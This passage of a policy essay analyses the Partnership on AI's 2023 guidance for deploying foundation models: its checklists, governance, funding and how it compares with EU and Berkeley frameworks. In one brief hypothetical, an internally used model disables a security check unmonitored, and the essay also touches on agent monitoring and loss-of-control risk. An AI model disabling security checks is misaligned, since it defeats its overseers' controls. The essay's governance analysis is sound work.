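The website describes closed development as coming "before any potential public availability". In November 2024 the Partnership said the checklist for closed development also covers "internal deployments where models are directly integrated into products without public release", and that this might become more common, as it had with recommender systems. A social network's recommender, for instance, selects what millions of people see, although none of them can use the model directly.

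A model under development poses different risks from one inside a popular product, because the first affects few people outside the company while the second may affect millions. Yet the Partnership on AI's closed checklist has the same eight guideline headings as the website's list for unreleased models. Apart from its guidelines on labour and the environment, it covers only the stages before deployment. The table below compares the two closed lists with the restricted one.

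| Subject | Closed, website | Closed, checklist | Restricted, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security practices | Missing | Baseline | Baseline |
| Pre-systems card | Baseline, under the security heading | Missing | Baseline |
| Red-teaming by independent experts | Recommended | Baseline | Baseline |
| External evaluation | Missing | Missing | Baseline |
| Monitoring after deployment | Missing | Missing | Baseline |
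| Incident reporting | Missing | Missing | Baseline |

The checklist is better than the website in some ways. It has 26 baseline practices instead of 22, and a provider should now forecast a model's capabilities before developing it and choose independent red-teamers who have an incentive to find flaws. The Partnership also restored the missing security practices. But it did not give the misplaced text about pre-systems cards its own heading, so the card and the safety case disappeared from the closed checklist. A provider that wants both the security practices and the card has to combine the two versions.

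The closed checklist also shows signs of haste. It gives the definition of restricted access where the definition of closed development should be, and it refers providers to advice on public reporting "below" that isn't there. Most likely, somebody made it by deleting guidelines from the restricted checklist. If so, the missing guidelines may reflect an old assumption about unreleased models more than a new judgement that products containing a model need no monitoring.

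Leading developers now use unreleased models internally, which makes the omission more serious. Suppose a company lets such a model write code and run experiments on the company's servers for six months. Under the closed checklist, the company should have tested the model's security and brought in outside red-teamers. But the guideline on internal evaluation calls for tests "prior to release", and the company may never release the model. No guideline calls for monitoring the model's work during those six months, and none covers reporting the incident to a regulator if the model disables a security check.

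The red-teaming in the checklist gives outsiders some access, but red-teamers look for faults during an exercise and may learn little about how a model behaves over months of real work. A company could also follow the restricted checklist voluntarily, which would be the better choice for a model in heavy internal use, but the Partnership does not suggest this. Read literally, the checklists may not cover some of these companies at all, because the Partnership defines model providers there as organisations that train models and "distribute their components".

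### Promises and delivery

In October 2023 the Partnership on AI planned to update the guidance in 2024. It also planned to form a group to apply the guidance in practice and report case examples or analysis each year, to offer operational support, to explore how to share responsibility along the value chain, and to keep its model and release categories current.

The Partnership clearly kept its promise about shared responsibility, at least for open-weight models, with the July 2024 report. It is less clear that it kept its promise of an updated version. The report and checklists are substantial additions and could fairly be counted as an update, but the Partnership did not issue a new edition of the 22 guidelines or correct the website to match the checklists.

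Operational support was modest. The checklists are easier to hand to a product team than an interactive website. In October 2024, the Partnership also held an online workshop with MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that develops AI benchmarks. According to Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* (2024), practitioners and policy analysts discussed the state of AI evaluations and barriers to their adoption. This support falls short of a worked method for tasks such as writing a pre-systems card.

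The progress reports of 2025 and 2026 are the closest thing to the promised yearly analysis. In July 2026, the website still described the collaborative group as one the Partnership "will bring together". This is weak evidence that the group had not been formed, and mainly shows that nobody had been maintaining the page, which also described the work on shared responsibility as a future task two years after the July 2024 report.

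The evidence on regular updates is stronger. The latest update on the website dates from July 2024, and Google's chatbot still appears there as Bard, a name Google dropped in February of that year. As of August 2026, Partnership on AI's *Workstream* page for the guidance listed nothing after the blog post of 26 November 2024. As of 1 November 2026, its *Resource Library* showed no revised guidance among the entries from September 2025 onwards. The guidelines have almost certainly not changed since the checklists came out. This is awkward for an organisation that called the guidance a "living document" and, in that same November post, advised European policymakers to be ready to revise theirs.

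### Later work on AI agents

The Partnership remained interested in the subject but had shifted its focus to AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. Partnership on AI's *From Code to Consumer* (2024), published alongside the July report, described the map of the value chain as a baseline for understanding how agents would change the field. By November the Partnership was calling agents a significant next step in its work.

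Partnership on AI's topic page on agents lists three publications from September 2025, which cover detecting agents' failures in real time, international governance, and preparing for agent governance more generally. In the paper on failure detection, Srikumar, Chmielinski and colleagues from industry, academia and civil society distinguished agents by what their designers let them do. A constrained agent uses predefined tools and has only episodic memory, while an unconstrained one selects and combines tools itself, remembers earlier sessions and plans at greater length. They called for public discussion of norms for designing agents before companies deployed them widely.

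*The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, by Madhulika Srikumar and Eric Mibuari, followed on 7 October 2026. In software engineering, observability is how well people can work out what a system is doing from its logs and other outputs. The Partnership on AI lists the paper as a separate resource and does not indicate that it revises or withdraws the 2023 guidance.

The agent work is best understood as a supplement to the 2023 guidelines, which cover matters such as data workers' pay and the disclosure of training methods that remain relevant whether or not a model acts as an agent. Under the guidelines, the ability to act in the real world helps determine whether a model is frontier, but none of them is specifically about limiting an agent's tools or stopping it partway through a task. Real-time failure detection would be particularly useful for models in internal use, because the closed checklist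 has no monitoring guideline for them. But the Partnership has not added it to that checklist, so a provider would have to find the later papers and work out how they fit with the guidance.

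## Who wrote the guidance and who pays for the organisation

The Partnership on AI calls itself independent, and outsiders can check parts of that claim against the public record. Four useful tests are who had seats, who supplied the money, who could block a passage, and who controlled publication. A body can pass one test and fail another, for example by giving companies no seats but depending on their donations.

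### Seats in the working group and on the board

The Partnership on AI names 15 people as members of the working group for the 2023 guidance.

| Member | Employer | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Jared Mueller | Anthropic | Company |
| Jerremy Holland | Apple | Company |
| Reena Jana | Google | Company |
| Joslyn Barnhart | Google DeepMind | Company |
| Joshua New | IBM | Company |
| Harrison Rudolph | Meta | Company |
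| Jessica Young | Microsoft | Company |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | Company |
| Andrew Strait | Ada Lovelace Institute | Research or policy institute |
| Carolyn Ashurst | The Alan Turing Institute | Research or policy institute |
| Anthony M. Barrett | Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | Research or policy institute |
| Markus Anderljung | Centre for the Governance of AI | Research or policy institute |
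| Yolanda Lannquist | The Future Society | Research or policy institute |
| Kasia Chmielinski | Partnership on AI | Staff |
| Madhulika Srikumar | Partnership on AI | Staff |

Companies had eight of the 15 seats, or eight of 13 without the Partnership's own staff. Their interests sometimes differed. Meta was already publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models on their own servers, so a strict rule on open release would have hurt Meta far more than the other two. But every provider in the group would have had to pay for the tests, audits and reports that the guidance requests, and on those subjects the company members outnumbered the five people from institutes.

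Nobody in the group came from a trade union, a consumer organisation, or a group representing data workers or other people directly affected by AI systems. This is a gap because the document includes guidelines on data workers' pay and on job losses. Chinese providers were also absent, although some of them now publish the most capable open-weight models.

No civil-liberties organisation sat in the working group, but staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Omidyar Network sat on the steering committee. It is unclear how the two bodies divided the work, but Omidyar's Wafa Ben-Hassine credited the steering committee with developing the guidance, which suggests that it did more than approve a finished text.

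The working group accounts for only 13 of the more than 40 institutions involved. The others, which may have included unions, contributed in some other way. The total would count an institution once whether it attended one workshop or debated the wording all summer. Naming the working group was at least an improvement on earlier practice, as VentureBeat (2020) had reported that the Partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers.

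The board is more evenly divided. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from not-for-profit organisations. Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, a roster from before August 2025, lists 18 directors. Nine worked for companies (Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and the other nine for universities, foundations, nonprofits and the BBC.

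When the guidance came out, however, companies probably had a small majority on the board. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, which reproduces data from the organisation's tax returns, lists 15 directors for 2023. Eight worked for companies, and all eight seem to have been in post that October. The Partnership on AI restored the balance in 2024 through a planned expansion. It added six directors, only two of them from companies. One of the six was Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who had served on the steering committee.

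Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2026), its tax return for 2024, lists 17 of 19 voting directors as "independent" in the narrow sense used by American tax rules. A director generally qualifies if the organisation doesn't employ or substantially pay them, and if they and their family have no reportable dealings with it. Someone who works for a company that the organisation advises can still qualify. Because only two directors were not counted as independent, at least seven of the nine company employees on the board probably were.

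### Money

The Partnership on AI began with multi-year grants from six technology companies. Companies now supply 53% of its revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to its latest annual report. Those figures are from two years after the Partnership published the guidance, and the shares in 2023 may have been different.

The Partnership relied on donors' contributions for 91% of its revenue in 2023, according to its tax data, and most of the rest came from rent. The table gives ProPublica's figures in millions of dollars.

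| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The Partnership built up a reserve in its first two years, then spent more than it received for five years in a row. By the end of 2023 it had used more than half of that reserve, and the rest would have covered about ten months of spending. This made it risky to offend a large donor. Its published record contains no sign that a company threatened to withdraw money over the guidance, but staff could know how much the Partnership needed a donor's money without being threatened.

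Large donors provided much of the money. To keep its status as a public charity, the Partnership on AI has to calculate how much of its support comes from the public. Gifts from any one company, private foundation or individual count towards this only up to 2% of the organisation's total support over five years. For 2020 to 2024 that limit was about $700,000, so if a company gave $3 million, only the first $700,000 counted as public support. The Partnership reported public support of 52%, but this includes the first $700,000 from each of the largest donors, so members of the public did not necessarily give half the money.

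The amount above the limit was $15 million out of $33.3 million in contributions, so donors who gave more than $700,000 each must have supplied at least 47% of the total. Their share was higher if there were several of them, as there almost certainly were. The calculation doesn't separate companies from foundations, and American charities don't have to publish their donors' names, so an outsider can't work out how much the Partnership would lose if Google or Microsoft left.

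The Partnership's main protection against corporate influence is that companies can't fund particular projects. Partnership on AI's *Our Funding* describes three types of income: general operating funds, funds for specific projects "with explicit outputs and outcomes", and corporate contributions, which go to general operations. A company legally receives no goods or services in return for its contribution. In principle, Meta could not have sponsored the 2023 guidance or withdrawn its sponsorship halfway through because it disliked a draft.

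This rule is sensible, but it protects individual projects better than it protects the organisation. For-profit partners contribute annually, so a company unhappy with the Partnership's work can decline to give the following year. That would shrink the general budget, which pays for the safety team and everything else.

The Partnership has also accepted at least one earmarked corporate gift. In December 2024, the Partnership on AI (2024) announced that Microsoft had given money to a fund to set up an international body of expert advisers. The gift honoured Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and the Partnership's founding board chair. It may not have broken the Partnership's policy, which rules out earmarking only for "primary corporate funding". But the resulting SAIGE Council exists partly to ensure the Partnership's independence. According to the Partnership on AI, the council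 has 13 inaugural members, including employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, and the Partnership's chief executive chairs it. Most members are academics, and the council may well give good advice. It is still an odd safeguard, because Microsoft helped pay for it and is one of the companies from which the Partnership is supposed to stay independent.

Philanthropic donors are not neutral either, and they can earmark their money for a particular subject. In August 2023, while the guidance was in preparation, the Ford Foundation approved $400,000 for the Partnership's programme on openness and transparency in AI, and later added $150,000. A Ford director joined the board in 2024. The MacArthur Foundation gave $800,000 in general support in 2020, when one of its staff was vice-chair of the board. These foundations don't sell AI models, so they have less to lose from strict guidance, and their share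 of the budget gives the Partnership some room to disagree with companies. In May 2026, the Partnership received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders, for work on transparency and accountability (Partnership on AI, 2026).

### Power to block

The public record is weakest on who could stop a proposal. The Partnership on AI states that its partners contribute to its decisions but "never individually dictate" them. That rules out a formal veto for one company but leaves open whether several companies could block a proposal together, and the Partnership has not described a voting rule for the working group. In the Partnership's press release, Srikumar called the guidance a "consensus-based" framework, which implies that the group kept talking until nobody objected strongly.

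Consensus gives everyone some power to block proposals, but that power is much more useful to participants who oppose new requirements than to those who want them. Suppose an academic proposes that providers should never release a model that scores above a certain level on a test of biological knowledge, and a company objects. The group can drop the proposal, make it a recommended practice instead of a baseline one, or add "as appropriate". All three outcomes suit the company, which was content with no rule. The academic can also block proposals, but that doesn't help to add a requirement, so the academic's only real threat is to leave and say why.

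Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. When it joined, it had called for a "balanced mix" of business and civil society in AI policy and regarded ethical principles as only a first step towards binding safeguards. In its resignation letter, it complained about civil society's shrinking role and the companies' unchanged attitudes. It also blamed "the lack of consensus and radically differing views between stakeholders" for outputs that were of little use to its priorities. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and red lines, meaning uses of AI that nobody should allow, in place of approaches based on ethics or risk.

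This is the best available testimony about blocking, but Access Now was a member for only about a year, gave no example of a company striking out a particular sentence, and had come with an unusually firm position. A group that includes sellers of facial recognition was never likely to call for a ban on it. The letter can therefore support two readings. Companies may have held back a body that would otherwise have gone further, or the disagreement may have been too wide for any common text to satisfy Access Now.

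Terah Lyons replied that changing industry practice takes time, which did not really dispute the slow progress. Lyons also told VentureBeat that the Partnership chooses case by case where taking a position would have the most effect, and that its work on fairness and transparency had influenced how some companies handled those problems internally. The claim of influence was the most direct answer to Access Now's central complaint, but Lyons declined to name the companies, so nobody outside could check it. Withholding the names may have been necessary to keep the companies talking.

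The ACLU, another rights organisation, stayed in the Partnership on AI, although it had led or supported bans on facial recognition, much as Access Now did. In October 2023 Bhandari, then deputy director of its Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project, was quoted by the Partnership as calling the guidance "a critical contribution to public discussion" and saying that "we urgently need updated regulation" of the harms that automated systems already cause. Support on those terms is compatible with Access Now's criticism, because an organisation can think voluntary guidance worth having and still doubt that it will restrain companies unless a law backs it.

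Bhandari's statement is one of ten supporting the guidance on the Partnership on AI's web page for it. Six came from members of the Partnership's board and four from members of the steering committee or working group. The statements are evidence that participants, including some from outside industry, were satisfied, but none came from an outside reader.

The membership lists offer a small further clue. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020. None of them is among the partners that the Partnership on AI thanks in its latest annual report. The ACLU, Data & Society and the free-expression group Article 19 are still there, and newer partners include Thorn. The three organisations may have left for reasons unrelated to Access Now's, such as a lack of staff time. But they are among the best-known campaigning groups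 in the field, and without them the Partnership has fewer members likely to resign loudly over a weak document. (Anthropic isn't on the list either, although one of its employees helped write the guidance, so taking part in a project and being a paying partner are separate things.)

### Control of publication

The Partnership has a better case on publication. Its staff, headed by Srikumar, led the drafting, and the organisation issued the guidance under its own name. The Partnership says its directors approve the general research strategy but do not decide "the substance or outcomes" of individual projects. The stated purpose is to stop directors from dictating recommendations, even when those recommendations are bad for the founding companies' profits. If staff followed this rule, no company needed to sign off on the final text.

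A disclaimer on the guidance's web page supports this account. It warns readers not to take the text as representing the views of individual contributors or their organisations. A Microsoft employee, for example, could therefore accept a demanding guideline without committing Microsoft to it. But this also means that the list of contributors is not evidence that OpenAI agreed to publish a model's "key ingredients", or that the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the baseline practices strong enough.

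The separation between board and project was also incomplete. On 4 October 2023, the Partnership on AI (2023) announced that Jerremy Holland, Apple's director of AI research, would succeed Horvitz as board chair. Holland was also in the working group, so twenty days before publication one of the drafters became head of the board that oversees the staff who led the drafting. Joelle Pineau, a vice-chair appointed at the same time, ran AI research at Meta. Neither appointment breaks the rule as the Partnership describes it, since Holland could contribute to the text like any other member without deciding its outcome. Still, a junior researcher might reasonably hesitate to overrule the board chair on wording.

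The board also has indirect power. According to the 2024 tax return, it approves the chief executive's salary, and the chief executive proposes the chief operating officer's. The return also describes a conflict-of-interest policy that requires directors to disclose a financial interest in any "transaction or arrangement" the board is considering. That wording fits a case such as renting an office from a director's relative, but it is much less clear that it would apply to a director whose employer would have to spend millions of dollars to follow a recommendation.

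The Partnership has been more open about such ties elsewhere. Its *Funding Disclosure*, attached to another study, states that Apple was a founding partner and a donor, and explains the rule against earmarked gifts. The passage on who developed the 2023 guidance lists the contributors' employers but doesn't identify which ones give the Partnership money, though a similar note would have been easy to add.

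The board has since changed. Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC, became chair in 2026, so the chair no longer comes from a technology company. The Partnership on AI also appointed vice-chairs from the bank Capital One and from the AI Equity Lab, whose founder, Nicol Turner Lee, writes about unequal access to technology. In 2025, it had added Christina Colclough, an advocate for workers' rights, to the board, along with executives from Google DeepMind and IBM. Colclough's appointment partly makes up for the absence of unions, but it came nearly two years too late to affect the guidance.

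### What the text suggests about influence

The content of the guidance may also be evidence of who shaped it. Under the guidance, providers should pay data workers above the local living wage, carry out human rights due diligence (looking for ways their business may harm people's rights, and acting on what they find), and disclose severe effects on jobs. The due diligence is close to the human rights impact assessments that Access Now had wanted three years earlier. One might expect few requests that cost companies money or embarrass them if companies had controlled the drafting, so these requests suggest that outsiders had real influence.

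The omissions suggest the reverse. The guidance has no red lines of the kind Access Now wanted. It also sets no thresholds or deadlines on the points where a precise rule would have restricted companies most, and instead leaves each of those decisions to the company.

Neither pattern is strong evidence, because both have other explanations. A living wage for annotators may be a small part of the cost of building a leading model, so companies may have agreed to it without much argument. The proposal may also have come from the Partnership's own staff rather than the outside members, since the Partnership already had a programme on AI and labour. In principles dating from 2011, the United Nations asks companies of every kind to carry out human rights due diligence. The missing thresholds could reflect a lack of knowledge more than corporate pressure, since Srikumar and colleagues still had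 none to offer for open releases in July 2024.

An outsider would need the drafts to tell these explanations apart. If the June version had contained a computing threshold and the September version did not, they could ask who had objected and why. If no draft ever had one, corporate pressure would be a much less likely explanation. Minutes and the public comments would also help. The Partnership on AI makes its governing documents available on request, so a reader could check the bylaws, but these cover the board, not that summer's arguments over wording.

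Even a full set of drafts would not show all of the companies' influence. Staff who had worked with the same companies for years would have had a fair idea of which proposals those companies would reject. A staff member who wanted a threshold might have left it out of the first draft to avoid a week of argument, so there would have been no objection to record.

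## How it differs from guidance by companies, researchers and governments

Without the drafts, another way to look for companies' influence on the 2023 guidance is to compare the finished text with documents that other kinds of authors have written for the same companies. Four are useful here: a statement by three AI companies, a university's risk-management profile, a paper by a mixed group convened by a think tank, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

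### Who drafted the other documents

The companies' statement is the oldest and shortest. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) contains seven recommendations from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models. The three companies based the recommendations on their own experience, settled the wording among themselves and called the recommendations preliminary. They invited other organisations to get in touch but announced no formal consultation.

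Anthropic, Google and Microsoft gave statements of support, as did Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. But Liang added that "the legitimacy of the process" mattered as well as the result, and that academia and civil society should help write more detailed principles. Sixteen months later, the Partnership on AI published guidance close to what he had described.

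A statement from June 2022 does not fairly represent what companies can write on their own today. The Frontier Model Forum has since published longer technical reports, and the difference in detail would probably be smaller if those were used for the comparison.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted a voluntary framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). The profile has eight authors, is more than 80 pages long and is now in version 1.1. It sets nine steps as the minimum for any developer and links each to more detailed guidance. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 100 people from industry, government, academia and civil society contributed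 feedback or other help. However, the researchers published the profile under their own names and made the final decisions about its text.

The Berkeley group also tested the first version on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, rating the developer's performance on each step as high, medium, low or unclear. The test was limited because the group had only public information and was judging models that already existed. Still, it gave readers some idea of what following the advice would look like. The Partnership issued its guidance without a similar trial. The Berkeley group has since turned to AI agents, as has the Partnership. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the Berkeley group published a separate 67-page profile for agents in February 2026.

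The think-tank paper is *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In it, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) looked for common ground between supporters and opponents of open models. The 18 authors included Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, the Harvard law professor Larry Lessig and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. Being named as an author is a stronger commitment than appearing on the Partnership's list of contributors. But the paper covers points of consensus and open questions and does not list practices for providers, so it can't be compared with the others point by point.

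The EU's code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". The safety chapter is therefore the closest match for the Partnership's frontier lists. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects companies to test and secure such models.

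The title page of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists nine chairs and vice-chairs, whom the European Commission had appointed as independent experts. In their own account, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they say they spent nine months on several rounds of drafting, with feedback from providers, civil society and other experts, and had to make "difficult trade-offs". According to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD, the Commission and the member states still had to assess whether the published code was adequate. Each company could then decide whether to sign.

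| Document | Drafted by | Who could comment | Last word | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement, 2022 | Three AI companies | No formal consultation | The three companies | Seven short recommendations |
| 2023 guidance | Partnership staff with a mixed working group | Anyone, for 12 weeks | The Partnership | 63 baseline practices for a restricted frontier model |
| Carnegie paper, 2024 | 18 experts | Invited participants | The authors | Points of consensus and open questions |
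| Berkeley profile, 2025 | Eight researchers | More than 100 people contributed to the first version | The researchers | Nine minimum steps, with longer guidance on each |
| EU safety chapter, 2025 | Nine independent chairs and vice-chairs | Providers, civil society and experts | The Commission and member states | Ten commitments, some with deadlines |

The Partnership on AI and the EU both consulted companies, academics and civil society, and in November 2024 the Partnership wrote that the EU was "taking a similar multistakeholder approach". But companies had different roles in the drafting. Eight company employees sat in the Partnership's working group, while in the EU process companies sent comments to independent chairs, who could accept or reject them.

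### Evaluation by outsiders

The table below gives the main wording of the four practical documents on four subjects. The Berkeley column covers only the nine minimum steps.

| Subject | Company statement | 2023 guidance | Berkeley's minimum steps | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by outsiders | No mention | "sufficient model access, computational resources, and time" | "independent auditing", as appropriate | "adequate free access" after release, and outside evaluation before it with two exemptions |
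| Frontier weights | No specific advice | "err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" | "structured access or staged release", as appropriate | Release only if the risks are "acceptable" |
| Incident reporting | Disclose "lessons learned" | Report "critical incidents according to established criteria" | Report risk factors, as appropriate | First report within 2 to 15 days |
| Workers and rights | "high standards for the working conditions" of reviewers | Living wage, human rights due diligence, disclosure of labour-market risks | Identify impacts on "fundamental rights" | Consider risks to "fundamental rights" |

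In 2022 the three companies recommended "comprehensive model evaluation" but didn't suggest that outsiders carry it out. One of the clearest differences between the two texts is that the Partnership on AI made external evaluation part of its baseline for frontier models with restricted access.

The EU drafters defined evaluators' independence more exactly than the Partnership did. In the Future of Life Institute's edition, an "independent external" evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The Partnership called for "adequate independence" among red-teamers without defining it. The EU drafters also specified what evaluators should be able to examine after a model goes on sale, including its most capable version, any written reasoning it produces, and the version with the fewest safeguards, which can reveal abilities that the public version would refuse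 to use. A provider can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

The two academics who had only a week with a model before launch would be somewhat better off under the EU code. They could still disagree with the provider about whether a week was enough, since much of the chapter relies on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". The Partnership had no regulator for providers to report to, but under the code the provider would have to tell the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, what access and resources it had given the academics. It would also have to pass on any report they had written, subject to confidentiality.

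The 2023 guidance is stricter than the EU requirement for outside evaluation before release, because the Partnership's baseline has no exemptions. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopaedia entry, a provider can claim an exemption from the EU requirement if its model is "similarly safe" to a model that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

The EU's published drafts let outsiders see how the requirement for external testing changed. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the first draft, under which signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The final chapter is more detailed, but its exemptions make the requirement easier to avoid. Companies may have pressed for the exemptions, or the chairs may have worried that there were too few qualified evaluators.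 The texts alone don't show why the exemptions were added, but researchers can see from them what to ask about, which they can't do from the Partnership's finished guidance.

### Publishing the weights of a frontier model

None of the four documents bans publishing frontier model weights. The companies hoped in 2022 that their principles would be useful "regardless of release strategy", but several of their suggestions, such as limits on how often a customer can use a model, work only if the provider hosts the model.

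The Partnership's default is more cautious than the EU code's. The Partnership advises restricting access to every frontier model at first, whatever its test results. The EU code lists initially keeping the weights private as only one example of a possible safeguard, so a provider that finds the risks acceptable could publish the weights on the first day.

The EU code is stricter than the 2023 guidance about how a provider decides whether to proceed. For the main risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must then decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and can't proceed if they are not. Suppose a company worries that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under the 2023 guidance, it could start with restricted access and publish the weights once it felt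 confident in its risk management. The EU code would require it to have described the dangerous level of ability beforehand, and to explain to the AI Office why the model was safe enough to release.

However, the company still chooses the level, and could choose a lenient one if it wanted to publish. The Berkeley minimum has the same weakness. Barrett and colleagues called for "risk-tolerance thresholds" and quoted NIST's advice that work on a system with catastrophic risks "should cease in a safe manner", but they left developers to set the thresholds.

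The EU chapter also has an exemption that resembles Moonshot's release principle. A provider doesn't have to follow the chapter's security commitment if its model is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. There is little point in securing a model when a more capable one is publicly available, but the exemption means that one company's decision to publish weights can lower the security expected of others.

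### Incident reporting

The difference in precision is greatest here. Under the EU code, the time a provider has for its first report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

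The period begins when the provider learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Criminals might use a hosted model to break into a hospital's computers and steal patient records. If this counts as a serious breach, a provider that has signed the EU code has five days to report it. The 2023 guidance sets no deadline for reporting it.

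The EU chapter also covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model goes on sale, unlike the Partnership's closed lists.

The lack of regulators explains some of these gaps better than a lack of nerve among the Partnership's drafters. The EU had passed a law and set up an office to receive reports, while in October 2023 most providers had no AI regulator to notify. A two-day deadline is not much use without someone to receive the report. The Partnership could still have defined a critical incident or suggested a deadline for telling customers.

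The other two documents are even vaguer. Berkeley's minimum steps are more about communicating risks than reporting particular incidents. The companies' statement recommended publicly disclosing lessons about safety and misuse, but didn't specify when or in what form. Incident reports under the EU code, by contrast, go to the authorities, and the public may never see them.

### Workers and rights

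The 2023 guidance covers the widest range of social effects, but the companies had already addressed the treatment of workers. In 2022 OpenAI and its two partners wrote that providers should treat "all labor in the language model supply chain with respect" and make sure that labellers could opt out of a task. The Partnership's baseline includes the same right to opt out, so that right is not evidence that outsiders won a concession. The living wage is better evidence, because the three companies had not mentioned pay. They had not mentioned human rights due diligence or the disclosure of severe labour-market risks either.

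Under the EU safety chapter, providers should consider risks to fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression, when they look for possible large-scale harms. But the four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A provider could conclude, for example, that its model's effects on privacy are not "systemic" in the law's sense and leave them out of its full assessment.

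The chapter covers the provider's own staff but sets no pay standard for data workers. As examples of a healthy attitude to risk, the drafters listed telling employees every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not punishing anyone who reports a danger to the authorities. These examples are weaker than a firm duty. The chairs also urged the Commission to open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers because they thought existing legal protection was inadequate.

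The Berkeley profile is somewhere in between. Its minimum steps for developers include identifying foreseeable effects on fundamental rights but don't cover data workers' wages. Barrett and colleagues expanded their treatment of labour-market disruption in 2025.

The Partnership's 2023 guidance covers social questions broadly, but its main gap is loss of control, which is missing from its risk map. The EU makes loss of control one of its four compulsory risks, and the Berkeley guidance includes it among severe or catastrophic harms.

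### The Partnership's own comparison, on transparency

The Partnership on AI compared its guidance with eight policy frameworks in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (Howell and Ifayemi, 2024). The comparison covered only documentation, meaning information that a provider records for regulators, other developers or the public. The frameworks were the EU's AI Act, a United States executive order (since revoked), NIST's framework, Britain's policy paper, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the Council of Europe's AI convention, the OECD's principles, and the safety commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul. Howell and Ifayemi read the texts, consulted experts from industry, civil society and academia, and tested their early conclusions at an online workshop in August 2024.

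A comparison of the frameworks found no serious conflicts, mainly because few were detailed enough to conflict. Most called for some combination of technical documentation, instructions for use, information about training data and incident reports, but they gave little detail on what these should contain and none on their format. For instance, one framework might call for a public summary of the training data, while another might only require the provider to keep a record.

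The frameworks also differed on which models needed extra attention. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The American threshold was ten times higher. Howell and Ifayemi made agreement on such thresholds an early priority, although the Partnership's guidance doesn't set one.

A numerical threshold makes it easier to tell whom a rule covers, but someone has to keep updating it, which guidance without a threshold avoids. By July 2025 the chairs of the EU safety chapter were warning that the European threshold might soon be too low. They had drafted the chapter for about five to 15 providers, and estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

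In the tables comparing nine texts, the Partnership's guidance was one of only three that called for documentation at the research stage. The two government texts required providers to notify the authorities about certain models (the American one also covered cybersecurity), whereas the Partnership's pre-systems card sets out the tests and safety plans in advance. The guidance was also the only text with an entry for severe labour-market risks.

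These results suggest that the guidance is unusually broad, but they come from the organisation that published it. Its staff chose the frameworks and categories, and used their own guidance as the point of comparison. None of the eight frameworks consisted of practices that companies had drafted on their own initiative, although the Seoul commitments were promises by companies. The comparison is therefore informative about government guidance but much less so about industry-only guidance.

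Howell and Ifayemi warned against agreement on a "lowest common denominator" and wanted civil society and poorer countries to have a larger role in policy forums where industry was already well represented. They also argued that voluntary frameworks from multistakeholder bodies could fill the gap while governments prepared regulation, and gave the 2023 guidance as an example. They may be right, but the Partnership had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

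The finding about missing detail is now partly out of date. The EU code's transparency chapter came with a standard form for documenting a model. For the most advanced models, providers must also give the AI Office a report that includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. They have to publish only a summary of that report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Partnership's "key ingredient list", by contrast, is for everyone, although its contents are largely optional.

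### Shared authors and shared wording

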